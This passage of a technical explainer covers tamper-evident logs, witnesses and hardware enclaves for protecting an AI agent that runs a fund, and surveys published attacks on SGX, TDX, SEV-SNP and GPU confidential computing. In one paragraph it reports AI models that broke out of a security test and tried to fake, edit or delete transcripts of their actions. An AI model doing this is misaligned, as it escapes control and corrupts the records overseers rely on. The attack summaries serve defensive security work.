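The firm could anchor more often. At the layer 2 price that Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate, anchoring every ten minutes would cost about $120 a year, and anchoring every entry about $1,200. On Ethereum's main network, the ten-minute schedule would cost about $360,000 a year. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests a compromise in which approvals, outside payments and similar high-impact events are anchored immediately and the rest in batches.

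Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, and they note that a host with a fast, reliable connection can just send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. At 512 bytes an entry, the fund's log would come to about 270 megabytes a year, so an outside auditor could keep all of it. The engineer couldn't alter or delete the auditor's copy.

### Witnesses against a second history

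Anchoring is also weak if the recipients do not compare the fingerprints they receive. The engineer could keep two internally consistent logs, sending fingerprints of one to the auditor and fingerprints of the other to the bank. Each recipient would check its own version and find no problem. This is called equivocation, or a split view.

A public blockchain prevents whoever controls the host from showing different records to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

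Another defence is to use witnesses, independent parties that sign a log's successive fingerprints. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, specifies what a witness must check and does not count witnesses that the operator runs. The operator sends a signed checkpoint with the log's size and fingerprint, and a proof that the new log extends the previous one. The witness compares that previous version with the last one it accepted. If they differ, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. The operator also has to declare a maximum time between checkpoints, so that others can notice a missing one.

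One witness can establish that a log only ever grows, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, but it takes several to rule out a split view. Möller, writing on the mailing list of the public-log project Sigsum, worked out how many. Suppose m of n witnesses are honest and the others will sign anything. The attacker's best plan is to show each version to half of the honest witnesses and have the dishonest ones sign both. The version with fewer signatures then has n − ⌈m/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If an auditor requires k signatures, the attack fails when

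k > n − ⌈m/2⌉.

The dishonest witnesses might also refuse to sign, so the number of signatures required, k, cannot be larger than the number of honest witnesses, m. Setting k = m gives k > 2n/3, where n is the total number of witnesses. The auditor should therefore require three signatures from four witnesses, or seven from ten. Requiring five from eight fails against three dishonest witnesses, because they can sign both versions while the honest witnesses split three and two, giving the versions six and five signatures.

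These numbers assume that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the network. Software can also miscount the logs. Docker's security advisory *CVE-2026-49834* reports that a verifier meant to require proofs from several logs counted individual entries, so one compromised log could meet the whole requirement.

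Somebody also has to read the log, because witnesses see only fingerprints and would sign a record of a fraudulent payment like any other. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to a backup that nobody restores. Valsorda's first version also lacked a freshness check, so the operator could have hidden new entries by showing monitors an old copy. Checking the time on the witnesses' signatures fixed this.

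Standards are emerging for keeping records outside the operator's control. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines independent services that register signed statements. A 2026 draft at the IETF, which publishes internet standards, applies this to AI agents. The agent's operator issues the records, and an independent custodian keeps them.

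### False and missing entries

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that after a full takeover, their system "cannot guarantee the truth of *newly written* entries". Forward security and witnesses don't change this, because the intruder has the current key and can write false entries with valid tags, which the host will anchor on schedule. Brömme describes a compromised logger that suppresses the real event and anchors a harmless substitute. An anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the record is true or that it came from the declared agent.

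The attacker may be the agent itself. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions.

An auditor also has to work out when the takeover happened, because log entries after that point can't be trusted. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder could hide that time by leaving the real break-in unrecorded and adding entries about a fake one hours later. The auditor would then trust hours of entries that the intruder wrote.

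Some events never reach the log. If the engineer signs a payment on another computer with the copied key, the log can be intact and still have no record of it. The firm can find the payment by comparing the log with the bank's statement, which the engineer does not control. For actions that leave no outside record, such as reading a confidential file, there may be nothing to compare. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the software that passes on the agent's requests inside an enclave, so that an auditor could check that it is the published version and records every request it handles. They have not built this, and the firm would have to trust the enclave's hardware instead of the host's administrator.

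## How hardware enclaves shut out the host administrator

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware shields from everything else on the host, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Unlike ordinary software, an enclave can prove its identity to an outsider, because the chip contains a secret key that no program on the host can read.

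### From launch to key release

Suppose the investment firm moves the agent that manages its $10 million fund into an enclave. The enclave is a virtual machine containing the policy engine, the $50,000 rule and the software that signs payments. An outside auditor keeps the signing key on a separate key server.

The engineer still runs the host, and so still starts the virtual machine. As the processor loads the machine, it computes a hash, called the measurement, of the machine's initial contents. The hardware may measure only the first piece of software, which then measures the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the agent. This chain has to include the agent's rules, because if the agent reads its limit from an unmeasured file on the host's disk, the engineer can edit the file without changing the measurement.

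The processor also gives the virtual machine its own temporary encryption key. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. An engineer who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Disks and network cards cannot read the protected memory either, so software in the enclave must encrypt whatever it stores or sends and put it in a shared buffer that they can read.

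Once it is running, the agent's software generates a new pair of keys and asks the processor for a report:

report = sign( m, H(public key), nonce ).

Here m is the measurement and H is a hash function. The nonce is a random number the key server has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. The manufacturer's certificates link the signature to a genuine chip. This procedure is called remote attestation.

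The key server checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, and compares the measurement m with the value the auditor expects. If every check passes, it encrypts the fund's signing key with the enclave's public key and sends the encrypted key to the enclave. The engineer's host carries the message but cannot decrypt it, because the private key exists only inside the enclave.

An engineer who alters the agent can still run it in an enclave and get a genuine report, but m will be different and the server will not release the key. An auditor who asked the host for a fingerprint of the agent's code lacked this protection. Attestation also lets a machine with an encrypted disk restart unattended, because the enclave can use its report to fetch the disk key. The administrator cannot get the key this way.

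A matching measurement shows which code started but not whether that code has flaws. If a malicious invoice exploits a bug in the agent an hour later, the measurement does not change.

### What root loses and what it keeps

An enclave stops some of the engineer's attacks but not others.

| The engineer's attack | With the agent in an enclave |
|---|---|
| Copy the signing key from memory | Blocked |
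| Edit the $50,000 rule or the policy engine | Blocked, because an altered version gets no key |
| Replace the model | Blocked if the measurement covers the model's weights |
| Forge approvals or bank balances | Possible unless the enclave checks where they came from |
| Restore an old copy of the agent's files | Possible unless the agent can check their freshness |
| Stop the agent or cut its connection | Possible |
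| Observe when the agent is active and how much data it sends | Possible |

The largest gain is that the signing key and the policy are now in the same protected program, so the enclave, unlike a separate signing device, signs only after checking the policy itself.

The firm has to do extra work to stop forged inputs. The enclave can verify approvals that the officers sign on their phones. The agent can also open an encrypted connection directly to the bank, so the host passes on the balance but cannot change it.

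If the enclave holds the log's keys from the start, it also prevents the engineer from copying the first key and forging later entries, though the engineer can still delete the file.

### What the processor makers offer

Intel's older product, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a chosen part of one application, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. With SGX, a developer has to separate the sensitive code from the rest, but the security claim then depends on relatively little software. Intel advertises that existing applications are simpler to move to TDX, but TDX adds the virtual machine's operating system and every library the agent uses to the trusted computing base.

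| Product | What it protects | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A chosen part of one application | Intel's chip and firmware, and the code in the enclave |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel's chip, firmware and TDX module, and all the software in the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD's chip and firmware, and all the software in the virtual machine |
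| NVIDIA confidential computing | Code and data on the GPU and on its link to the processor | NVIDIA's chip, firmware and online services, plus a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine |

When TDX came out, Intel described it as an addition to SGX, not a replacement, SecurityWeek reported at the time. But in October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX, and that it will support existing systems into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) reports that the processors are due in 2027. *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, interprets the decision as a tacit admission that AMD's approach suited hosting companies better. Firms that want a very small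 enclave will have fewer options on new Intel servers.

All these products replace trust in the host's administrator with trust in a chipmaker. This helps the fund because Intel and AMD do not employ the engineer. The separation is less clear with Amazon's Nitro system, because Amazon both runs the cloud and designs the isolation. Amazon says its operators have no access to customers' data on Nitro. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that such a promise is hard for outsiders to check, but a third party has reviewed Amazon's design.

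### Why the GPU depends on the processor

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. An enclave on the main processor does not protect a prompt or a model's weights once they move to the GPU. NVIDIA added protection to its GPUs with the H100 generation, but *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that this protection requires a host with SEV-SNP or TDX.

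A GPU's own protection depends on shutting the host administrator out of the virtual machine that controls it. A program on the main processor loads the model, prepares each request and sends the GPU its instructions, so the sensitive data is on the processor before it reaches the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, which configures the GPU, also runs on the processor. In NVIDIA's design, the driver sits inside the protected virtual machine and establishes a shared secret with the GPU, which both use to derive the keys that encrypt everything sent between them. If the administrator could see inside the virtual machine, they could read the data before encryption or take the keys.

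The virtual machine also checks the GPU. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University traced the procedure on an H100. A verifier in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. It then compares the GPU's signed measurements with reference values from a second NVIDIA service. The user therefore relies on NVIDIA for the key in the chip, the certificates and the definition of a correct GPU.

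Outsiders cannot easily judge whether NVIDIA deserves that trust, because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host might and tried to read the H100's whole 16-megabyte range of control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. The researchers could not work out what these fields do and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

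This dependence on the processor is a design choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator attests to a key server and receives encrypted data directly, so the host only passes on ciphertext. This design would need no enclave on the processor, but the accelerator would have to handle all the confidential data itself.

Chipmakers have mostly worked on strengthening the connection instead. The H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that combines Blackwell GPUs with TDX and withholds the GPUs' session keys until attestation succeeds.

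A newer standard lets a verified device exchange data with an enclave more directly, over a protected connection. Intel calls its version TDX Connect and expected the surrounding software to be ready in late 2025. In November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated the standard's device protocol at up to 400 gigabits per second on Azure Boost, its own networking and storage hardware. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* calls this an industry first.

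### Confidential inference

Inference means running a finished model on a user's input. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and the AI developer Anthropic describe how to do this on a machine whose operator should see nothing. Their paper presents a design and does not report tests of a working service.

A service using this design can aim to hide users' prompts and the model's answers, the model's weights, or both. Hiding the weights lets a developer run its model in someone else's data centre without handing over a copy. The user, the model's owner and the company that provides the machines should not have to trust one another with their secrets.

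To protect the weights, the owner encrypts them and stores them outside the enclave. The enclave contains a general-purpose program that loads and runs models. It attests to a key server and receives the decryption key, much as the fund's agent receives its signing key. The program contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them. All the parties can therefore inspect its source code for ways it might leak data.

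To protect a prompt, the user's device checks the enclave's report and encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key. Many services instead encrypt prompts only as far as the provider's front-end computers, which decrypt them and pass them on. The provider can then read every prompt, even if the model runs in an enclave.

Apple introduced a similar consumer service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone. In Apple's published design, each software release is listed in a public log, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers that attest to running a listed release. Apple cannot secretly send one user's requests to a special version, because that version would also have to appear in the log. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so the user still has no independent chipmaker to rely on.

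### Omega, a platform for agents in enclaves

Agents need more than private inference, because they also call tools, keep records and send messages to each other. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built to protect these activities too. Its threat model includes an attacker who controls the cloud's hypervisor, operating system, storage and network, and who can read unprotected memory and delay, forge or replay messages. The model assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing.

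Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that AMD's hardware provides inside it. It does not give each agent its own machine because such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's processors support only about 500 on one host. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the other software as it loads. Below it is the software that schedules the agents and checks every tool call and message against a policy. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, where a hijacked agent cannot reach the policy engine. Unlike the rings in Microsoft's toolkit, these levels are enforced by the processor.

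Omega's policies can limit how often an agent calls a function and can require a user's permission. Such a limit would stop the fund's agent from emptying the fund in small payments.

After users verify the platform once, each result comes with a report covering the agent's code, the model, the policy, the input and the output. The investment firm could use such a report to show a client which rules applied when the agent made a payment. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that only a genuine Omega system can produce a valid report, assuming the chips' own attestation works.

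A prototype of Omega ran on a server with AMD processors and one H100 GPU, using a small Llama model and a set of tasks on simulated websites. Each step of a task took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way to separate programs. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a setup that gave each agent its own enclave. Confidential mode on the GPU reduced the model's output by less than 3%.

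These numbers do not include the time Omega needs to measure components. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, although the system can save and reuse most of the results. More importantly, the prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels, which are Omega's main protection against a hijacked agent, and the researchers tested it without the measured boot. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, which is plausible because each switch takes about a hundredth of a millisecond.

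These delays are negligible for a fund that makes a few payments a day. The firm's main burden is engineering the enclave and deciding who may change what runs inside it.

### Agents with their own keys, and who can update them

The auditor's key server has a copy of the fund's signing key, so the auditor could misuse it. The firm could instead let the enclave generate the key, so that no person ever has it. The bank would check the attestation report and register the enclave's public key.

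This arrangement appeals especially to developers whose agents trade on blockchains. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys agents that sign their own transactions and points out that whoever has the key controls the assets. Nobody can reverse a finished transaction, so one leaked key can cause a permanent loss. Algithami also describes a move towards threshold signatures, which divide the power to sign among several key holders.

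An agent that alone has its key may still be controlled through the updates its software will need. Each new version has a new measurement, so the firm has to decide before launch whether a new version may receive the old version's key, and who can approve that.

If nobody can update the enclave's code, the engineer cannot install a malicious version, but the firm cannot fix a bug either. If the key exists only in the enclave's memory, a power cut destroys it. The fund's bank could register a new key after some paperwork, but the fund might permanently lose access to money on a blockchain.

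Anyone who can approve a new version alone effectively has the key, because they could approve a version that reveals it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this point about model weights. In their example, an attacker takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the key server's policy to permit decryption outside the enclave. The attack succeeds even though the enclave works correctly. If the fund's engineer can edit the list of approved measurements, moving the agent into an enclave achieves very little.

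Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key server. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can change its policy. A server on the owner's premises is out of the provider's reach, but it is difficult for the owner to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The key server can also run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. This is awkward with some current products because their enclaves have no permanent storage of their own.

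The approvers also need to know that a measurement comes from the source code that people reviewed. A measurement is a hash of the compiled program, and someone who controls the computer that compiles the source can insert a back door that no reviewer of the source will see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and check that they get identical files. The firm's auditor could run this check before adding a new measurement to the list.

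If the firm fixes a flaw but leaves the flawed version's measurement on the list, the engineer can still start that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more formal separation, in which one body writes the rules, agents carry out tasks in attested enclaves, and another body checks the results. Ruan works for a foundation that promotes its own blockchain token, and the paper illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical case. The separation is still relevant to the fund because an enclave can enforce a rule but cannot determine who should be allowed to change it.

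The chipmaker can also make changes. TDX relies on Intel software called the TDX module, whose specification includes procedures for updating it (Intel, 2026). When a trusted component needs a fix, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls for the parties involved to install the new version, and attestation lets outsiders check that they have. The fund's key server should therefore refuse hosts with outdated firmware as well as unknown versions of the agent. The fund also has to accept that Intel can change part of the trusted computing base, which matters if a state can pressure Intel.

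### What the chipmakers exclude

Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for both processor and GPU enclaves as covering confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so a host can switch off the fund's agent without breaking any guarantee.

Some side channels are the customer's responsibility. Researchers showed that a malicious host could infer data from a TDX machine by watching its use of shared parts of the processor. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent such attacks by following Intel's guidance. The fund's developers would have to write code whose pattern of memory use does not depend on its secrets, and check that the libraries they use meet the same requirement.

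Physical attack is the most important exclusion. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who monitors the connection between processor and GPU or removes the GPU from the server, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Under this model, the H100 could leave its memory unencrypted because the memory is in the same package as the GPU, and an attacker who tried to reach it would probably destroy the chip.

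Main memory is easier to reach because it is on separate modules that plug into the server. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module, can read or disturb the traffic between them. Intel acknowledges in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that researchers have used such boards against several generations of its server processors. Intel and AMD both regard these attacks as outside the scope of their memory encryption.

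An enclave can therefore stop an engineer who logs in to the fund's server from another city, but it may not stop a technician who can open the server. This weakness is more serious for AI developers that expect states to try to steal their models. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that the top two call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks. A developer that wants to reach those levels with today's processors has to guard the building as well.

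## How enclaves have been broken by those who run or hold the machine

If the agent runs in an enclave, the engineer who administers the fund's server can no longer copy the signing key from memory or edit the $50,000 rule. This protection depends on the processor working as its maker describes. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published about a dozen attacks on server enclaves. Some require only the engineer's control of the host's software. Others also require someone to open the server and fit a small circuit board. Chipmakers generally fix the flaws used in the software-only attacks but decline to fix those used in the attacks that require physical access.

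### The table that protects AMD's virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory, but encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting or swapping encrypted pages. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a list in main memory, the Reverse Map Table, of who owns each 4-kilobyte page and what they may do with it. The hardware checks this table at every memory access. A small security processor on the same chip fills in the table when the server starts. It also signs the attestation reports, and it runs only firmware that AMD has signed.

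The table must also protect itself, but it can't until it is complete. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) used this gap to break SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attack needed only one 8-byte write to the table, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD released fixes.

The next attack targeted the path the security processor uses to write to the table. Those writes cross the chip's internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric, and the server's BIOS configures part of that network. The BIOS comes from the motherboard's maker, and a host administrator can replace it, so AMD's threat model treats it as untrusted. AMD had locked the routing rules for main memory, but Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the rules for attached devices took precedence, so a malicious BIOS could still misdirect the writes. The server started normally with a corrupt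 table. Without physical access to the server, an attacker could then use the hypervisor to read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

The researchers told AMD about the Fabricked attack in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. AMD issued patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

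Later attacks on the same network include *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), in which the hypervisor makes the security processor read old values from main memory while newer ones are in the main processor's cache. AMD had assumed that both processors always read the same value at the same address. The attack succeeded every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Schlüter and Shinde used it to inject code into a fully attested virtual machine and to bias its random number generator, which programs use to create keys. AMD acknowledged the flaw and gave it a vulnerability number.

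XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack in which the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks pass even though part of the real table is uninitialised. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which servers that run language models usually have. The researchers switched on debugging for a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it, and the security processor then read and wrote the machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They tested one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

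In a second Mior test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. The fund's engineer could use this attack to start an agent without the $50,000 rule. The auditor's key server would then give that agent the signing key, because its report would contain the expected measurement.

The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, because the flaws are separate. AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in December. *BREAKFAST* (2026), which describes another attack on the same internal network, proposes a stop-gap for each cause of its attack but also argues for more basic changes to SEV-SNP. Four attacks on that network in a year make a good case for those changes.

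These attacks are all on AMD processors, but that doesn't show that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and his co-authors also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks, but found them proprietary and undocumented. They studied AMD's because AMD publishes more of its documentation and code.

### Faults and leaks inside the processor

Many server processors run two threads of instructions on each core. With SEV-SNP, one thread may belong to a protected virtual machine and the other to the host. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that the host could use an undocumented setting on its own thread to disturb the virtual machine on the other thread.

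The setting affects the stack pointer, which marks a program's place in a region of memory that holds temporary values and the addresses to return to after each subroutine. The host could shift this pointer by up to 640 bytes. The program would then use the wrong value or continue from the wrong place, even though the host could not read the program's memory. Zhang and colleagues used the fault to recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, log in to a virtual machine without the password, gain administrator rights inside it, and run their own code in its kernel.

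StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that support SEV and have the second stream switched on. Switching it off stops the attack but slows the processor somewhat. The researchers reported the flaw in March 2025, and by the time they published in January 2026, AMD had released patches to the microcode, which controls how the processor carries out instructions. The attack on the login service suggests that the fund's enclave should not have a login service. Virtual machines made from ordinary server images often include such services by default, and an attacker could use a flaw like this against each of them.

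*SKYFALL* leaks data instead of altering it. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a protected virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache, and the hypervisor can read it through gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier flaw. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key this way. The key is weaker evidence than the register values, because the researchers had changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They expect a real attacker could reach the same moment by using a known technique to run the virtual machine one step at a time. AMD dated its microcode fix 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the firmware in November.

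On Intel's TDX, the host can learn a good deal without breaking the encryption. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces and looks each one up in a table. The host cannot read the table's contents, but it can infer which parts of memory the program uses, and these depend on the text. *TDXRay* (2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, reports that a malicious host could reliably reconstruct users' prompts from one recording of these accesses. In a separate test, the researchers recovered an encryption key from a program whose table lookups depend on secret data.

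This is a serious result for confidential inference. Intel responded that software inside the enclave can avoid such leaks by following Intel's guidance. That is correct in principle, but the researchers point out that developers lack practical tools even to measure the leakage. For the short term, they suggest oblivious RAM, which hides a program's real memory accesses among others so that the pattern does not depend on the data. They also call for long-term improvements to TDX itself.

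### Two weaknesses in encrypted memory

The physical attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt main memory. The first weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If K is the key, a the address and x the data, the memory holds

c = E( K, a, x ).

Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

Suppose the fund's agent keeps the number of approvals for the current payment at a fixed address. The number is 0, 1 or 2, so the address always holds one of three ciphertexts. A technician who records the ciphertext during a few payments whose approvals are known can match each ciphertext to its number, and can then read later approval counts without the key. Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way. If each part of a secret key determines which of 16 known values a program reads next, someone who can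 recognise the 16 ciphertexts learns the key four bits at a time.

The second weakness is that the processor can decrypt the data it reads but cannot check its freshness, meaning whether it is the latest version. Restoring old files would make the fund's agent lose its record of this week's spending, and a device on the memory connection can have the same effect by discarding every update to the encrypted total.

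Adding a keyed tag (a MAC) to each value, as secure logs do, does not stop an attacker from replaying an old value with its old tag, because the two still match.

### Interposers for $50 to $1,000

The attacker exploits either weakness by placing an interposer between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer records the traffic, while an active one changes it.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an active interposer called Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros, for servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one. After the processor has checked at start-up for addresses that share a memory cell, the interposer makes two addresses lead to the same cell. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the researchers could read and write any data in an Intel SGX enclave and falsify the attestation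 of an AMD virtual machine. Intel and AMD had fixed an earlier version of the attack, BadRAM, in software, but KU Leuven says the underlying weakness is in the hardware.

WireTap is passive, also works on DDR4 and costs about $1,000. It built a dictionary of ciphertexts from an Intel SGX enclave and produced attestation reports that looked like a genuine enclave's.

Current servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record than older memory. Earlier research had put the cost of a memory-recording setup at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built one that works on DDR5 for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines with every security update installed. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while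 it ran inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide ciphertext from a device on the memory connection.

TEE.fail's interposer can only observe memory traffic, and it has to slow the memory down to do so. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an active interposer that runs at DDR5's full speed. It silently discards chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading old data. The parts cost $159 per set when the researchers bought ten sets, not counting labour or development. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one visit to fit the board, which takes minutes. After that, the attack runs entirely from software.

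On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the machine's attestation status did not change. They also wrote the measurement of a legitimate program into a malicious machine, so the processor signed a false report.

TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks only some of these attacks. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated the attacks on a victim's memory only in the default mode. The false measurement works in both modes, because the attacker tampers with their own virtual machine, under its own encryption key.

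### What one attestation key can do

A key that encrypts one server's disk protects only that server, but every verifier that accepts the manufacturer's certificates will accept an attestation key's signature, wherever the signer is.

In the fund's case, the key server releases the signing key to anyone who presents a validly signed report with the approved measurement. A thief with an attestation key from any Intel server of an accepted type can forge such a report on a laptop, without running an enclave or going near the fund's server. The thief puts their own public key in the report, along with the nonce that the key server has just sent. The signature and certificates are valid, so the key server encrypts the fund's signing key with the thief's public key.

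The fund's security therefore depends on the physical protection of every server whose reports its key server would accept. Suppose there are N such servers and each has an independent chance p of falling into the hands of someone who extracts its key. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 10,000 servers has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being broken into, the chance that at least one is broken into is about 63%. The real chance is higher, because anyone can buy a server and attack it at home.

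Chuang and colleagues tested this on working services. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. With an extracted key, a malicious operator could read BuilderNet's secret configuration and trade ahead of its users undetected. The researchers also attacked GPU workload software from Phala, a network that rents out computing power. They passed off a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, then ran a chat interface for a language model with no hardware protection.

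The GPU attack works because, as SecurityWeek reports, NVIDIA's confidential computing uses the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor. If an attacker forges the virtual machine's report, nothing ties the GPU's report to the computer that receives the user's prompts, so the user has no protection even if NVIDIA's own keys are safe.

Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, gave every participating enclave the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network. An AI developer that sends the decryption key for its model weights to thousands of enclaves takes a similar risk.

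### Attested connections to the wrong machine

A stolen attestation key is most useful to an attacker who can also redirect a connection. Web browsers and most other programs protect their connections with TLS, a protocol in which the server presents a certificate that proves its name. Some systems combine TLS with attestation, so the client also learns which software the server runs.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard called TLS-a. Both send the attestation evidence in place of the certificate. The client can confirm that some genuine enclave runs the right software, but not that the enclave belongs to the company it meant to contact. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes the resulting diversion attack, in which someone who controls the network and has the attestation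 key of "any machine in the world" can redirect the connection to their own machine and receive the confidential data.

According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Sardar's team tried seven ways of cryptographically binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay. In a relay, the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected products include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which is meant to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them.

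Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that said the field's core mechanism is broken. Anjuna has an interest in the matter because it sells confidential computing software, but its main point is fair. The researchers broke a way of combining two protocols, and developers can combine them better. Attestation was designed to identify software, and the designers of these systems dropped the check on the server's name.

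Adding the certificate back is necessary but may not be enough. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid attestation report prove little if they come from different machines. Its system, TLSLatch, keeps the certificate and ties the attestation to information specific to the current connection. The researchers built it for existing, unmodified services and tested it on processors from the Chinese company Hygon. The fund's key server should likewise require the certificate and the attestation to come from the same end of the same connection.

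### What the chipmakers will and will not fix

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks "are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on interposers. Both companies had published this limit on their protections before the attacks appeared.

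Chuang and colleagues note that server enclaves are designed for data centres whose operator provides the physical security, while many customers adopt them because they don't want to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, but a provider can open its own servers. So can its technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit, and a government that can compel access.

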